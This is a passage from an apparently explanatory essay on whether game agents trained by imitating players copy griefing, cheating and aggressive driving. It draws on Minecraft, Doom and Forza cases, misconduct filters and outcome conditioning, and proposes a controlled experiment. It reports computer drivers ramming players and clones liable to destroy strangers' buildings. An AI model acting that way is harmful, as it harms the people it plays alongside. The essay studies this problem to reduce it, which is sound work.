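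The way the agent chose its actions also kept stray shots possible. It always took the most likely movement, because sampling made it move jerkily, but it sampled firing, jumping and reloading. These actions seldom had a probability above 50% in any one frame, so if it had always taken the most likely option, it would hardly have fired at all. Designers of a shooter therefore can't get rid of rare bad shots just by making the agent always choose the most likely action.

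Cheaters could easily have been in the footage. The recording script followed whichever player was currently doing best, to collect skilled play, and a player with an aimbot often does best. If 1% of matches had one cheater among 20 players, and the cheater always led, the script would have recorded cheating for 57 minutes of the 95 hours, compared with about 3 minutes if it had picked players at random. Pearce and Zhu mention the game's "widespread cheating problem" only to explain why the game restricts automated control, and they don't report checking the footage for cheating. The trained agent, however, aimed about as well as a casual player and was poor at aiming up and down.

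The agent also had few ways to spoil a match. It could move, jump, aim, reload and fire, but it couldn't type in the chat or drop its weapon. Pearce and Zhu report that it reliably distinguished teammates from enemies, which is some evidence that it hadn't learned to attack its own side.

### Cautious and aggressive clones in Doom

In *Behavioural Cloning in VizDoom*, Spick, Bradley and colleagues at Sony (2024) wanted to create agents with distinct personalities. Ten people played 41 deathmatches of the shooter *Doom II* against each other, producing about four hours of recordings. The team then trained separate agents on individual players.

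| Player and style of the clone | Player's deaths per match | Clone's deaths | Damage done by clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanCeiling, cautious | 7.89 | 7.6 | 1,134 |
| NebulousFellow, mixed | 12.86 | 10.2 | 1,200 |
| PointlessSolitaire, aggressive | 11.14 | 10.9 | 1,294 |

The names are random pseudonyms. The people fought each other and the clones fought the game's bots, so the table is better for comparing clones with each other than with the players they copied. The clone of the cautious player kept to the edges of the map, as that player did, and died least often. The clone of the aggressive player spent more time in the dangerous centre, did the most damage and died most often.

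This is reasonable evidence that an agent can copy a particular person's level of aggression, but all of the aggression was within the rules. Spick and colleagues also chose three of the best players, all trying to win, so the recordings probably don't show anyone trying to ruin the game.

Counts alone can mislead anyone who wants to measure misconduct. In the study by Spick and colleagues, an agent trained on the three weakest players died 8.7 times, less often than the mixed and aggressive clones. The researchers watched it play and found that it often got stuck on objects and spent much of its time in the corridors, where there was hardly anyone to kill it. The death count alone would have made it seem fairly cautious. An agent that damages other people's buildings could similarly look malicious when it is only clumsy.

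The team also trained agents by reinforcement learning, against copies of themselves. On a measure of how differently two players turn the camera, the cloned agent was 0.0214 from the human players and the reinforcement-learning agents were 0.1407 from them, nearly seven times as far. The reinforcement-learning agents turned quickly and jerkily, which helped them aim. Their camera movement was more like that of a player with an aimbot than the clone's was, although they had never learned from human players.

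### Training choices that hide or exaggerate a habit

The earlier claim that an ideal clone repeats each behavior as often as players do assumes a particular training objective, which game agents don't always use. This matters when a search finds no copied misconduct.

Pearce and Zhu first trained their agent to predict a single mouse movement, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. At a fork between two paths, the agent aimed midway between them, because the average of the players' movements minimizes the squared error even if no player ever made that movement. Pearce and Zhu solved this problem by having the model choose among 19 sizes of horizontal movement and 13 of vertical movement, with a probability for each.

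The same change affects whether an agent can copy an aimbot. Suppose that 2% of players in a given situation use one, which swings the view 300 units to the right, while the others keep still. Under the first method, the best prediction is a movement of 6 units every time, which is useless. Under the second, the agent makes the full swing 2% of the time. Spick and colleagues used a version of the first method for the mouse, so their agents would probably not have copied such a rare habit even if the recordings had included it.

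Other training choices can instead make misconduct more common. Spick and colleagues built their training batches so that a chosen action, such as attacking, appeared in half of the examples. This stops a model from ignoring uncommon actions, but it also makes the model overuse them. If players attack in 10% of all frames but in only 2% of the frames of a particular scene, raising attacks to half of the training examples would teach the model to attack in that scene about 16% of the time. An agent trained this way could misbehave much more than anyone it learned from, and the footage alone would not explain why.

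### A team game and a building contest

*Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an agent trained on human play, using more than 100,000 matches of *Bleeding Edge*, an online game in which small teams fight each other. People varied in how readily they fought or fled and in how much they explored. The agent varied less and played mostly alone, while people often cooperated or fought in groups.

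Uniformity is mild evidence against the view that a clone reproduces every kind of player, since a uniform agent leaves out minorities and griefers are a minority. But the study compared broad styles and did not measure misconduct. It is also hard to say whether playing alone counts as misconduct, because the agent's teammates may feel abandoned, just as they would if a player refused to help out of spite.

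The MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 are more relevant to property damage. Teams trained Minecraft agents to do tasks that are hard to score automatically, including building a house in a village without harming the village. Human judges compared videos of two players at a time and chose the one that had done the task better.

Judges therefore had a reason to mark down an agent that knocked a hole in a villager's wall. But they chose between two videos by weighing the damage along with everything else, such as whether the new house had a roof, so the rankings don't show how often agents vandalised the village. The organisers' demonstrations also came from people trying to do the job properly, so an agent that learned from them and damaged the village was more likely to be incompetent than to be imitating a griefer.

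Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agent fits the same pattern, as does the clone described in the section on preference training, which took each of three harmless routes about as often as the players did. Agents copy common conduct fairly well, but nobody has carefully checked whether they also copy rare, harmful conduct.

### Forza's opponents and the players they learned from

*Forza*'s developers, by contrast, say that its computer opponents, called Drivatars, did pick up bad driving from players. Drivatars learned from telemetry, the game's own record of how people drove, rather than from video, so there was no need to work out which buttons a player pressed. *Forza* is therefore only indirect evidence about agents that learn from a screen.

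The idea came from Microsoft's research lab in Cambridge, and the first *Forza Motorsport* used it in 2005. According to Xbox Wire's article on *Forza Horizon 2*, the system took data from players, adapted it to the track and conditions, and drove the car through a virtual controller. At first, each console learned only from the people who used it. With *Forza Motorsport 5* in 2013, the learning moved to Microsoft's servers, which could use data from every player with an internet connection.

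Before that game came out, Turn 10's Dan Greenawalt explained how a Drivatar might learn what is usually called brake-checking, which means braking suddenly in front of another car so that it has to swerve or collide. In an interview excerpted by Operation Sports, he said the system doesn't need to identify the manoeuvre. If 300,000 of a million people did it, the system would learn that people do it, on which tracks, with the other cars in which positions, and whether they do it to friends. A particular Drivatar would do it only if its owner had trained it to.

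This describes well how copying could pass on a foul without anybody intending it, but it doesn't report an actual case, because Greenawalt was speaking before release and made up the numbers. Greenawalt had, however, seen people commit fouls. Asked about Drivatars running into players, Greenawalt told an interviewer quoted by ScreenCrush that players usually cut in front of the computer's car, slam on the brakes and get hit. In those crashes the human was driving badly, so a player's clip of an opponent ramming them doesn't by itself show that the opponent was at fault.

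The studio expected sabotage and tried to prevent what Siliconera called "Griefatars" by not recording wrong-way driving. A program can easily detect wrong-way driving, but brake-checking is harder to detect because drivers brake in front of other cars at every corner.

*Forza Horizon 2* followed in 2014, with races across open country. Xbox Wire says that its Drivatars put more weight on a player's aggression and willingness to take shortcuts, and that some opponents might bounce off the player's car in a tight turn. The Drivatars also found cross-country shortcuts of their own, which surprised the developers. So even in a system built to imitate players, some of an opponent's behavior may not have come from a player's recording.

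### How harmless ramming became rude

The most specific account of copied misconduct is GamesRadar+'s 2015 article *The AI drivers in Forza 6 think rain is weird*, in which Turn 10's creative director, Bill Giese, divided players into two groups. He said those who mainly played the solo career "want to win and they don't give a crap who's there". They bounced off other cars, hit them side-on and used the rewind button, which undoes a mistake. People who mainly raced each other online were more polite, and Giese said their Drivatars were "cleaner" as well. Online players who tried the career were surrounded by copies of the ruder group. *Forza Motorsport 6* therefore added an option to reduce the opponents' aggression.

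Giese's comparison is somewhat like an experiment. Both groups used the same game and learning system, but the players in one group behaved worse, and so did their copies. This is the best evidence in the *Forza* history that opponents learned misconduct from people, rather than misbehaving because of a fault that affected every car. But Giese gave no figures, and the two groups probably differed in other ways, such as skill. A weak driver's copy may hit other cars because it brakes too late.

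Most of the career players had also done nothing wrong. Their opponents were controlled by the computer, so ramming one harmed nobody. The harm began when the game put a copy of that driving into a race with a person who minded. This is similar to the earlier example of the agent that learns demolition from people knocking down their own houses. Searching the career players' records for griefing would have found little, because little of what they did met the definition used here.

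Greenawalt later told Ars Technica, according to Dexerto's summary, that Drivatars began to show "weird inaccuracies" once the data came from the servers. The developers had to find ways to sort and refine that data. Greenawalt didn't say that the inaccuracies were misconduct, and they may have been ordinary errors from a large amount of uneven data. But the players ranged from strict simulation racers to people who only wanted to smash things up.

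Turn 10 responded partly by adding rules on top of the learning. According to Dexerto, the system did not let a stranger's Drivatar make deliberate contact with a player's car, even if the person it copied drove that way. The rule did not apply to friends' Drivatars, which makes sense, since a friend's bad driving may be part of the fun. Because of the rule, players saw less of the bad driving than the system had learned, so counting collisions with strangers' Drivatars in those games would mostly measure how well the rule worked.

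### Why Turn 10 stopped copying players

In July 2023, Turn 10's Chris Esaki announced that the next *Forza Motorsport* would not learn from players' driving. Gamer Matters quotes him as saying in a video stream that the team had "ripped it all out". He explained that "if you're crashing into other cars, that'll come through into the game", so people ended up racing unsafe drivers.

Esaki was in a position to know, and he said plainly that opponents copied players' bad driving. He was also promoting the replacement, and unsafe driving was only one of the reasons for it. The studio also wanted opponents that could match the fastest people without cheating. In the official post, Esaki says the computer drove each track 26,000 times to find the fastest line. On one track, with the same car, the new opponents were 13 seconds faster than the hardest ones in the previous game.

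The old system may also have copied players less closely than its publicity suggested. PC Gamer's *Forget all that 'Car-PG' stuff, the AI is what makes Forza Motorsport* (2023) says that the previous game's opponents followed routes drawn by a designer, about three for each circuit, and could only apply the brakes or throttle fully or not at all. It calls them slow and predictable, and says they didn't make mistakes. That is hard to reconcile with Esaki's description of them as little hooligans. Perhaps the players' data changed how closely an opponent followed those routes and how it treated nearby cars, while the routes determined the rest of its driving. If so, the system could reproduce only a few of the players' habits.

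Collisions continued after the copying ended. The same PC Gamer preview calls the new opponents "ruthless, and downright reckless", and its writer enjoyed the crashes enough to beg Turn 10 not to tone them down. Turn 10 Studios' *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025) reports that the opponents still hit other cars and ran off the track in traffic. They had learned to drive one ideal line very fast, and did badly when other cars forced them off it. To fix this, the studio trained them on several lines so that they could move from one to another.

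These crashes had a technical cause that didn't require a human example. They don't refute Esaki, because the old opponents could have copied bad driving and the new ones could have crashed for a different reason. But they weaken any argument that infers a rude driver in the data from a car ramming a player. Turn 10 published no collision rates for the two systems, so we don't know whether the change reduced ramming, or by how much.

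### Who was bowie knife99?

The aggressive Drivatar mentioned earlier, bowie knife99, became famous within a week of *Forza Horizon 6*'s release in May 2026. Windows Central's *WHY IS HE ALWAYS BULLYING ME* describes players posting many clips of it ramming them.

The press gave at least three explanations:

- 80 Level described it as a Drivatar that mimics real players, and GAMINGbible (2026) repeated a report by Kotaku that it copied one real person.
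- Insider Gaming's *Who is BowieKnife99?* said that many Drivatars are based on real players but that the developers also put in additional drivers, of which this was the most infamous.
- Game Industry Library said that the game's opponents use no human driving data at all and only borrow players' names and car designs.

The last explanation is consistent with what Esaki said about *Forza Motorsport*, where opponents kept players' names and cars but not their driving. However, it comes from an unsigned summary, and a different studio, Playground Games, leads the *Horizon* series. The first explanation is consistent with how Drivatars worked for most of their history, and journalists may have assumed that they still work that way. How quickly the opponent became notorious doesn't help to decide between them, because a copy could have used driving from earlier games, as the opponents in *Forza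 Motorsport 6* did.

Playground's own statements don't establish whether the agents copied misconduct from players. Pure Xbox's *Four 'Areas Of Improvement' Are Already Being Worked On* (2026) quotes the studio's launch-week response that some opponents were too fast to compete with. It mentions neither bowie knife99 nor players' data. Playground Games' *Forza Horizon 6 Series 2 Release Notes* (2026) list better difficulty balancing in June, and its *Forza Horizon 6 Italian Exotics Release Notes* (2026) list a July change to reduce "excessive AI collisions on corner entries". A general correction like that could reduce collisions whether they came from a copied habit or a fault in training, so it doesn't reveal the cause.

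This opponent's driving may not have been unusual. If every Drivatar rams a player in one race out of ten, one that appears in 100,000 races will ram players 10,000 times, while one that appears in 5,000 will do so 500 times. The first will seem 20 times as aggressive. Once its name becomes a joke, players will also notice and post its collisions while ignoring those of other cars, and some will attack it first. PC Gamer's *Forza Horizon 6's latest patch may have quelled Bowie Knife99's rage* also mentions other Drivatars that forced players off the road.

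Comparing bowie knife99's collisions per race with those of other opponents at the same difficulty would help show whether it drives more aggressively. Playground could also swap its name with that of an obscure Drivatar without telling anyone. If players then complained about the other car, now named bowie knife99, reputation would explain the complaints. If they still complained about the original car under its new name, its driving would be more aggressive, and the studio could check its records to learn whether a person or a simulation had produced that driving.

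If the opponent learned to ram from a real player, one rude driver's behavior spread through a very popular game. If it learned only in simulation, it is, like the racing agent GT Sophy, an example of ramming that no person demonstrated. Until the source is known, the clips don't support either conclusion.

### A test that would settle it

The missing experiment resembles one by Li and colleagues, who trained models on known amounts of abusive forum posts. It would mainly require footage in which the experimenters know exactly who is griefing.

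One version could use Minecraft. Volunteers would record three training sets of 100 hours, each with 20 hours of people blowing up houses with TNT and 80 hours of ordinary play. The sets would differ only in who owns the houses. In the first set, players destroy only their own houses. In the second, they destroy strangers' houses for one of the 20 hours, and in the third, for ten, so griefing makes up 0%, 1% and 10% of the three sets. A sign outside each house names the owner, and the player's name stays on the screen. The owners can agree to this beforehand, as long as the recording shows no trace of the agreement.

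The training sets need to contain equal amounts of demolition. If the clean set had no explosions, its agent might leave strangers' houses alone only because it had never learned to light TNT, and researchers would mistake this lack of skill for restraint.

The experimenters then train identical agents on the three sets and put each one into several situations:

| Situation | What it would reveal |
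|---|---|
| Beside a stranger's house, TNT placed, lighter in hand | Whether the agent griefs when it is easy |
| In the same village with food and ordinary tools | Whether it goes looking for trouble |
| Beside its own house, TNT placed, lighter in hand | Whether it can demolish a house at all |

An ideal clone should light the fuse in the first situation as often as the players in its footage did. The experimenters can count that beforehand, so the copying view can be tested against a number. In the invented figures used earlier, half of griefing recordings and 1% of the others include such a scene. The predicted rate is then 34% for the agent trained on 1% griefing footage and about 85% for the agent trained on 10%. If cloning loses rare conduct, the 1% agent should behave much like the clean one, and only the 10% agent should cause trouble.

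The ordinary village requires more sessions. If the 1% agent reached such scenes on its own as rarely as the players did, it would destroy a stranger's house in about 0.5% of sessions, and a tester would need about 600 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. The 10% agent would do it in about 5% of sessions, so 59 would be enough.

Experimenters need to count accidental damage separately from deliberate damage. An agent may dig through a neighbour's wall because it misjudged a turn, or set off TNT while trying to place a torch. Suppose that every agent accidentally damages strangers' houses in 8% of sessions and that copied griefing adds another 2 percentage points. If experimenters counted all damage together, they would need about 3,200 sessions per agent to reliably distinguish 8% from 10%, but only about 400 to distinguish zero from 2% if they could separate out the deliberate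 cases.

Deliberate damage is hard to distinguish from accidents because nobody can ask an agent about its intentions. Reviewers who don't know which agent they are watching could look for a connected sequence of actions, such as fetching TNT, placing it against the wall, lighting it and stepping back. They could also compare damage to the agent's own house with damage to strangers' houses, since a clumsy agent should damage both about equally often. *Forza* has a system for assigning fault in collisions that, according to Forza's *In the Garage*, learned mostly from players' own crashes. A similar system could help here, but fault doesn't establish intent, since a driver who brakes too late is at fault for a crash they wanted to avoid.

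Two agents trained on the same footage from different random starting points can behave differently, so each training set needs several agents. Five per set would make 15. Pearce and Zhu needed two to five days to train and test each version of their agent, typically on four graphics cards. At that rate, the whole experiment would occupy one such machine for one to two and a half months, which is well within the means of a university laboratory. A larger company should still repeat it with more footage, because an agent that does not pick up a habit from one hour of griefing might learn it from a thousand hours.

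The experimenters should also repeat the experiment with the signs and names removed, to test the earlier argument that a clone can learn harmful demolition from innocent footage. Each set of footage has the same 20 hours of demolition, so without those clues the three kinds of agent should blow up strangers' houses about equally often.

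## Whether filtering the footage removes the problem

If agents copy griefers and cheats, the obvious remedy is to remove those players' recordings before training. OpenAI filtered the Minecraft video it found for VPT and kept only about a quarter, but it selected videos by what appeared on the screen, not by how the players behaved.

### How OpenAI cleaned its Minecraft videos

Baker and colleagues wanted video of ordinary single-player games on a computer, because they would test the agent in that setting. They searched for phrases that mostly turned up beginners' guides and first episodes of a series. They rejected any video whose title or description contained a blacklisted word, such as "playstation", "timelapse", "animation" or "multiplayer". About 270,000 hours of video remained.

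Excluding videos labeled "multiplayer" probably removed more griefing than any other step, since a player alone in a world has nobody to grief. But it worked only if the uploader used that word, so a video titled "Day 40 on our survival server" would have passed the filter.

Next, five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, sorted 8,800 still images from the videos into three groups: survival mode with a clean picture, survival mode with something laid over the picture (a channel logo, a caption, the player's face), and everything else. In survival mode, players have to gather their own materials and can die, so the game shows a row of hearts for health and a row of drumsticks for hunger, and the workers looked for those two rows. The labelling cost $319.96.

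The team used an image model called CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then trained a standard classifier to predict the workers' label from those numbers. They ran the classifier on three frames from every second of video and kept the videos in which it labeled at least 80% of frames clean. They then smoothed the labels over seven frames at a time, so that one misjudged frame wouldn't break up a scene, and kept only the clean stretches of at least five seconds. That left about 70,000 hours of video.

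A player who burns down a neighbour's house in survival mode has hearts and drumsticks on the screen throughout, so this classifier would accept the whole scene. It might even remove evidence of ownership, because if the uploader added a caption naming the owner, those frames would count as unclean.

Baker and colleagues filtered mainly for simplicity and to save computing time, and thought a large enough model trained on everything would probably also have played well. They considered the risk of offensive behaviour, such as contractors spelling out insults in blocks, but saw no attempts in the recordings they watched. They accepted that a model could learn such behaviour from web videos, but expected it to be too rare for the model to reproduce. That expectation is reasonable for insults, which take many correctly placed blocks, but less so for lighting a fuse. An act that is rare overall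 can be common in particular situations, as in the earlier example where 1% griefing footage produced a 34% chance of an explosion.

The team also made a subset of about 3,000 hours from the first five minutes of videos with words such as "new world" or "from scratch" in their descriptions. Players that early in a game have no TNT and usually no neighbours, so selecting footage by stage of the game is an easy way to avoid griefing. However, an agent trained only on such footage would learn just the opening minutes of play.

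### Choosing by activity, by game and by player

For NitroGen, Magne and colleagues cut 71,000 hours of video to 40,000. They removed stretches in which the player was mostly idle, because a model trained on all the footage too often did nothing. They describe no screening for misconduct or violence, and 11 of their 30 test tasks are combat tasks.

One collection of 38,739 gameplay videos would be unusually easy to screen because it comes from only 818 creators. Watching ten minutes from each creator would take about 136 hours. Reviewers could drop creators who grief habitually, but they would miss many who do it occasionally.

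Lumine 2 was evidently not meant to be a peaceful agent, since it plays *Cyberpunk 2077* and *Diablo IV*, which involve a great deal of killing. But Zou reports that the model and its gameplay data are public, so outsiders can search the data for misconduct and test filters on it.

Google DeepMind's SIMA project made its main choices before recording any footage. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that follows written instructions in 3D games. The researchers avoided games with extreme violence, including some that were scientifically interesting, and agreed behavioural "red-lines" with their ethics and safety teams. They used paid participants and focused on single-player play. They also removed low-quality data using unspecified rules of thumb.

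Avoiding violent games mostly removes aggression that the rules allow, rather than misconduct, and it can leave plenty of destruction. The SIMA games include *Goat Simulator 3*, in which most quests involve wreaking havoc, and *Teardown*, in which players carry out heists in a world they can completely demolish. This destruction harms nobody, because the games invite it and no other player is present. Ramming computer-controlled cars in *Forza*'s solo career harmed nobody either, but the AI drivers modeled on the people who did it later rammed players who disliked it.

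*SIMA 2* (2025), by the same team, also relies mainly on paid participants. It describes "heuristics and score metrics" for removing low-quality data. A quality score may not filter out misconduct, since footage of skilled griefing can still be high quality.

Paying for footage is probably the most reliable of these methods. People who play alone and know that their employer is recording them have little reason or opportunity to grief. Paid footage is also expensive. Baker and colleagues paid their contractors $20 an hour. At that rate, 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million, and the 500,000 hours used to train Pantograph's agent Pan would have cost $10 million.

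### Signals that a misconduct filter could use

A team that wants to keep web footage or players' own recordings has to detect any misconduct in them. Player reports are the easiest signal to collect, but they are often wrong. In the 2018 talk *Robocalypse Now*, John McDonald of Valve, which makes *Counter-Strike*, compared them with VACnet, a neural network for detecting cheaters. Experienced players who reviewed recordings of the suspects convicted in 15% to 30% of the cases from player reports and 80% to 95% of those from VACnet. Removing everyone reported by another player would therefore remove mostly honest players.

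A ban is better evidence, but it applies to a whole account rather than to specific moments of play. If a developer deletes all footage from banned accounts, it also loses those players' honest matches, and footage from cheaters who were never caught stays in the training data.

Game logs can contain information that the footage doesn't show. Operators of Minecraft servers can install add-ons such as CoreProtect, which record who placed and who broke each block. A filter could use these records to flag players who destroy blocks that someone else placed. In the TNT example, this would mostly settle who owned the blocks, but not whether the owner consented. Chat could help establish consent if the owner typed "go ahead, blow it up", but not if they agreed by voice. But video from the web usually comes without the server's logs.

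A classifier can look for cheating in how a player moves and aims. In *AntiCheatPT*, Loo, Luzkov and Burelli (2025) trained one on data from 795 matches of *Counter-Strike 2*. It correctly classified 89.17% of short stretches of play.

A developer can't judge from that figure alone whether the classifier would make a good filter. If 1% of clips are bad, a detector that approves every clip is right 99% of the time. At the same rate, a detector that correctly classifies 89% of good clips and 89% of bad ones would catch 890 of the 1,000 bad clips in a set of 100,000. It would also wrongly flag 10,890 good ones, so more than nine in ten of the clips it removed would be good.

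### Blame for collisions in Forza

*Forza Motorsport*'s system for assigning fault in collisions comes closer to detecting griefing. The game uses it to give time penalties, but a developer could also use it to filter driving data. Two leads of Turn 10's simulation team explained the system's history in Forza's October 2024 interview.

The first version used rules that designers wrote by hand. A rule that worked for one kind of incident failed for another, so the team replaced the rules with a neural network trained on collisions that people had labelled. The network classified about 80% of collisions correctly when the game launched and about 89% a year later.

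By March 2024, overall accuracy had improved, but the network wrongly assigned fault to a player in as many as 10 of every 100 collisions, up from about 4 at launch. The best-known complaint came from drivers who were penalized after being hit from behind. A filter with this fault would remove the victim's careful driving from the training data and could keep the driving of the person who hit them.

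The first network assigned blame wrongly partly because it received the cars' throttle, braking, steering and expected speed, but not which parts of the cars had touched. Adding this information let the team find and label rear-end collisions, and by the autumn the rate of false blame was at its lowest yet.

The labelling was slow. On some days the game recorded more than a million collisions, and for a long time one employee did most of the labelling. With extra staff, the team reviewed about 1,000 incidents a week. Blame for a demolished house would be harder to assign than blame for a crash, because racing games record every car's speed and position. Even with that data, the developers aimed for 99% accuracy only on crashes so simple that someone who knew nothing about racing could judge them.

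### A filter that catches nine in ten

Suppose a developer has 100,000 clips, 1% of which show misconduct, and a detector considerably better than those described above. The detector catches 90% of the bad clips and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones.

| | Before filtering | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad clips | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Good clips | 99,000 | 1,980 | 97,020 |

Filtering reduces misconduct from 1% of the collection to about 0.1%, but also removes 2% of the good clips. More than two-thirds of the removed clips show no misconduct, but losing them hardly matters if they are a random sample of ordinary play.

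Most of a griefing detector's false alarms will probably be good clips that look like griefing. Suppose all the bad clips show people demolishing other players' buildings, 3,000 of the good clips show legitimate demolition, and those 3,000 account for 90% of the filter's 1,980 false alarms. The filter then removes 1,782 of the legitimate demolition clips, or 59%, but only 0.2% of the other good clips. An agent trained on what remains has much less footage showing how to clear a building site.

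The filter is also less effective than the first calculation suggested. Griefing made up 1,000 of the 4,000 demolition clips (25%) before filtering and 100 of 1,318 (about 7.6%) afterwards. Misconduct in the whole collection fell by about 90%, but griefing's share of the footage that teaches an agent when to demolish a building fell by only a little more than two-thirds.

In a shooter, the players a cheat detector wrongly flags would probably be the best ones, because their aim is most like an aimbot's. Removing their footage could deprive a studio of some of its most useful recordings if it wants an opponent that can challenge experts. Losing footage of legitimate combat would also make the agent worse at the game without making it better behaved.

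People can correct many of the false alarms by watching the flagged clips. If each clip lasts 30 seconds, watching all 2,880 takes 24 hours, compared with 833 hours for the whole collection. But Medal receives about 3 billion uploads a year. If its clips had the same mix, the same detector would flag about 86 million of them, which would take 720,000 hours to watch.

Human review of the flagged clips won't catch the 100 bad clips that the detector missed, and neither will running the same detector again. These are probably the subtle cases, such as a player who loses on purpose while appearing clumsy.

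### What a filtered agent does beside the house

In the earlier TNT example, griefers lit the fuse beside a stranger's house in 50 recordings and ordinary players left the house alone in 99, which gave the clone its 34% rate. If a filter catches 90% of the griefers and removes nobody else, 5 of the 50 remain:

5 / (5 + 99) ≈ 4.8%

This is a large improvement, but an agent with a short memory that got into this situation ten times in a session would still destroy at least one house in about 39% of sessions.

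The rate rises to about 9% if the filter also mistakenly removes half of the recordings of ordinary players because they were carrying TNT near someone else's house. Those recordings are valuable because they show people who could have griefed but chose not to.

A very strict filter might delete every recording with TNT near a stranger's house. The clone would then have to rely on similar recordings, such as those of players blowing up their own houses. It could still blow up a stranger's house, as in the first TNT example, even though the footage no longer contained any griefers.

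A developer could instead add 500 more recordings of players reaching the same spot and leaving the house alone. The clone's griefing rate would then fall from 34% to about 7.7%, and no one would have to identify a griefer. At five minutes each and $20 an hour, those recordings would cost about $830. The cost would grow with the size of the collection, and the method works only if the agent can tell that the house belongs to someone else.

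### The dispute among language-model researchers

Researchers have tested filtering much more thoroughly on text, and they disagree about when it is wise. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, quality and toxicity of the training text. Removing the most toxic documents made the models produce less toxic text, but also made them worse at identifying it. Removing the least toxic documents instead made them better at identifying it.

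Li and colleagues' experiment with posts from the forum 4chan is another reason for caution about filtering. The model trained partly on those posts started out more toxic than the one trained without them, but ended up less toxic after preference training. Li and colleagues' explanation is that with more toxic text in the data, the model's internal representation of toxicity becomes more distinct from other features, so later training can suppress toxicity more precisely.

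If game agents behave the same way, the value of a filter depends on what happens to the agent afterwards. People can download NitroGen as it was after cloning, so any misconduct that Magne and colleagues left in the footage could affect its users directly. A company that corrects its agents before release would have some reason to leave misconduct in the footage. However, an agent is unlikely to form a distinct internal representation of griefing if the footage doesn't show who owns a burning house.

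*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest case for filtering. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities, but the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

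These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments removed different things. Making a biological weapon requires specialised knowledge that a model is unlikely to work out from other text, while being rude requires hardly any. Most griefing is more like rudeness, since any agent that can dig through rock can dig through a neighbour's wall. Exploits depend more on specialised knowledge. If a bug duplicates diamonds only after an exact series of odd steps, an agent cloned from footage without those steps probably won't find it. Filtering may therefore work better against exploits than against vandalism. But an agent with a long memory might still copy the trick from another player on the same server, and reinforcement learning might rediscover it.

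More recent work supports adding good examples. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

No one has published an equivalent of these experiments for game agents. Experimenters could extend the Minecraft test described in the previous section by training agents on three versions of the 10% griefing set: unchanged, with all the griefing removed, and filtered by a realistic detector that makes mistakes. They could then give all three groups of agents the same preference training to check whether Li and colleagues' reversal occurs in games.

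### Recognising griefing without learning to do it

Longpre and colleagues' result suggests that filtering out griefing may leave an agent less able to recognise it. The agent may not realise what is happening when someone asks it to carry TNT to a neighbour's house, and it may keep planting wheat while a stranger burns down its barn.

Game agents can lack abilities that were missing from their training data. *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent that plays the open-world game *Genshin Impact*. The agent didn't use fast travel, which moves a player instantly to a distant point, on its own initiative. *Lumine* attributes this mainly to the absence of fast travel from part of the training data. Certain ways of recovering from mistakes were absent too. Neither gap involves misconduct, but an agent trained on footage without arson could similarly lack the ability to deal with an arsonist.

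A careful filter can avoid much of this problem by removing the griefer's recording and keeping the victim's. The victim's footage shows what griefing looks like and how people respond to it, and the actions an agent learns from it are innocent. A filter that deletes whole matches would lose this footage and, by the earlier estimate for *Valorant*, discard nine hours of honest play for every hour of cheating.

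Developers can also use the removed clips to train a separate classifier that recognizes griefing and cheating but never controls a character. Turn 10 already separates judging from acting, since the network that assigns blame for collisions doesn't drive the cars. Agents built on language models could also know from text what griefing is, even if their gameplay recordings contained none. SIMA 2, for example, starts from Google's Gemini, and its developers trained it on a mixture of gameplay and Gemini's general data to preserve its existing abilities.

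A third method keeps the bad footage in the agent's own training but stops the agent from imitating it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tried this on text in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. Their models received toxic passages as context and learned to predict the harmless text that followed, but were not rewarded for predicting the toxic words. The models became better at recognising toxic content without producing more of it.

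For a game agent, this would mean giving each action in the cloning objective a weight:

Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ | hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is all the information available to the agent at that moment. The weight wᵢ is 0 while the player is griefing and 1 otherwise. An agent with a memory would still have the griefing in its history while learning to predict what players did next. NitroGen has no such memory, so it would gain little from this.

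The method still needs a detector to set the weights, so it would miss the same subtle cases as a filter. A weight of zero only leaves the agent to learn from the other recordings, without teaching it that griefing is wrong. If the detector misses 5 of the 50 griefers beside the stranger's house, the clone will still light the fuse about 4.8% of the time.

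## Whether asking for good outcomes removes the problem

Unlike filtering, outcome conditioning doesn't require anyone to find the griefers. The developer labels every recording with its outcome, trains the agent on all of them, and then asks it for a good outcome. Games log wins and scores automatically, so a studio can label the recordings with almost no extra work. Whether this method removes misconduct depends on how well the misbehaving players did.

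### Training on everything, then asking for a win

An ordinary clone learns π(a | h), the probability of each action a given all the information available to the agent, h. An outcome-conditioned agent learns π(a | h, R), where R is the result the recording eventually reached. The result isn't known during play, so the developer sets R to the one they want.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) popularized the approach. Its model takes in a repeating sequence of three items: the points still to come, the screen and the action. If a recording ends with 100 points and the player has 30 so far, the first item is 70. When the agent plays, the developer sets a starting target and the program subtracts points as the agent scores them.

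Chen and colleagues tested the model on four Atari games, after training it on 500,000 moments of play recorded while another program was learning. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100, the model scored 267.5 in *Breakout*, and a clone trained on the same data without result labels scored 138.9. In *Pong*, the model scored 106.1 and the clone scored 85.2. Their scores differed little in the other two games.

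They also compared it with the cruder method of cloning only the best-scoring recordings. The two methods did about equally well in most of the simulated movement tasks where they tried both. Asking for a high score therefore works much like keeping only the high-scoring recordings, except that the agent also learns about the game from the others.

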